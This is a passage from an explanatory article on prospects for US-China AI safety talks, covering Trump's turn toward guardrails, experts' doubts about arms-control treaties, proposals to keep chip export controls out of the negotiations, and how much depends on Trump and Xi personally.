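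Trump's change of mind in November gives the theory some support. KJZZ notes that he spoke of guardrails as technology outages were increasing in the United States, and soon after midterm elections in which voters of both parties had opposed unlimited building of data centres. It adds that the outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. These problems at home may have moved him more than the July attack on one company. He gave a simpler reason himself, that the technology "may be too super".

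### How much the relationship can bear

Many American specialists think the United States and China can manage little more than talks for now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House security official, said the September summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead.

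Some want the talks to be limited in scope. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends an exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls. It also recommends that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts, to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. The Carnegie Endowment likewise opposes easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

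Keeping chip controls out of the talks would protect them from the dispute most likely to wreck them, but it would also take away the main thing the United States could offer China. Belfield's plan relied on access to chips to persuade states to accept inspection, and Xi's officials have asked for looser chip controls at every stage. Without that offer, China would have reason to accept inspection only if it feared the technology or if the United States accepted equal limits.

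Modest talks can still prepare countries for broader cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic first step is for each country to describe how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Officials have little basis for the trust that a stag hunt requires if they have never heard their counterparts discuss the danger.

Progress also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and his cabinet disagrees about how many chips to sell to China. An unwritten understanding about military AI could disappear when either leader leaves office, and later governments would have no text to argue over.
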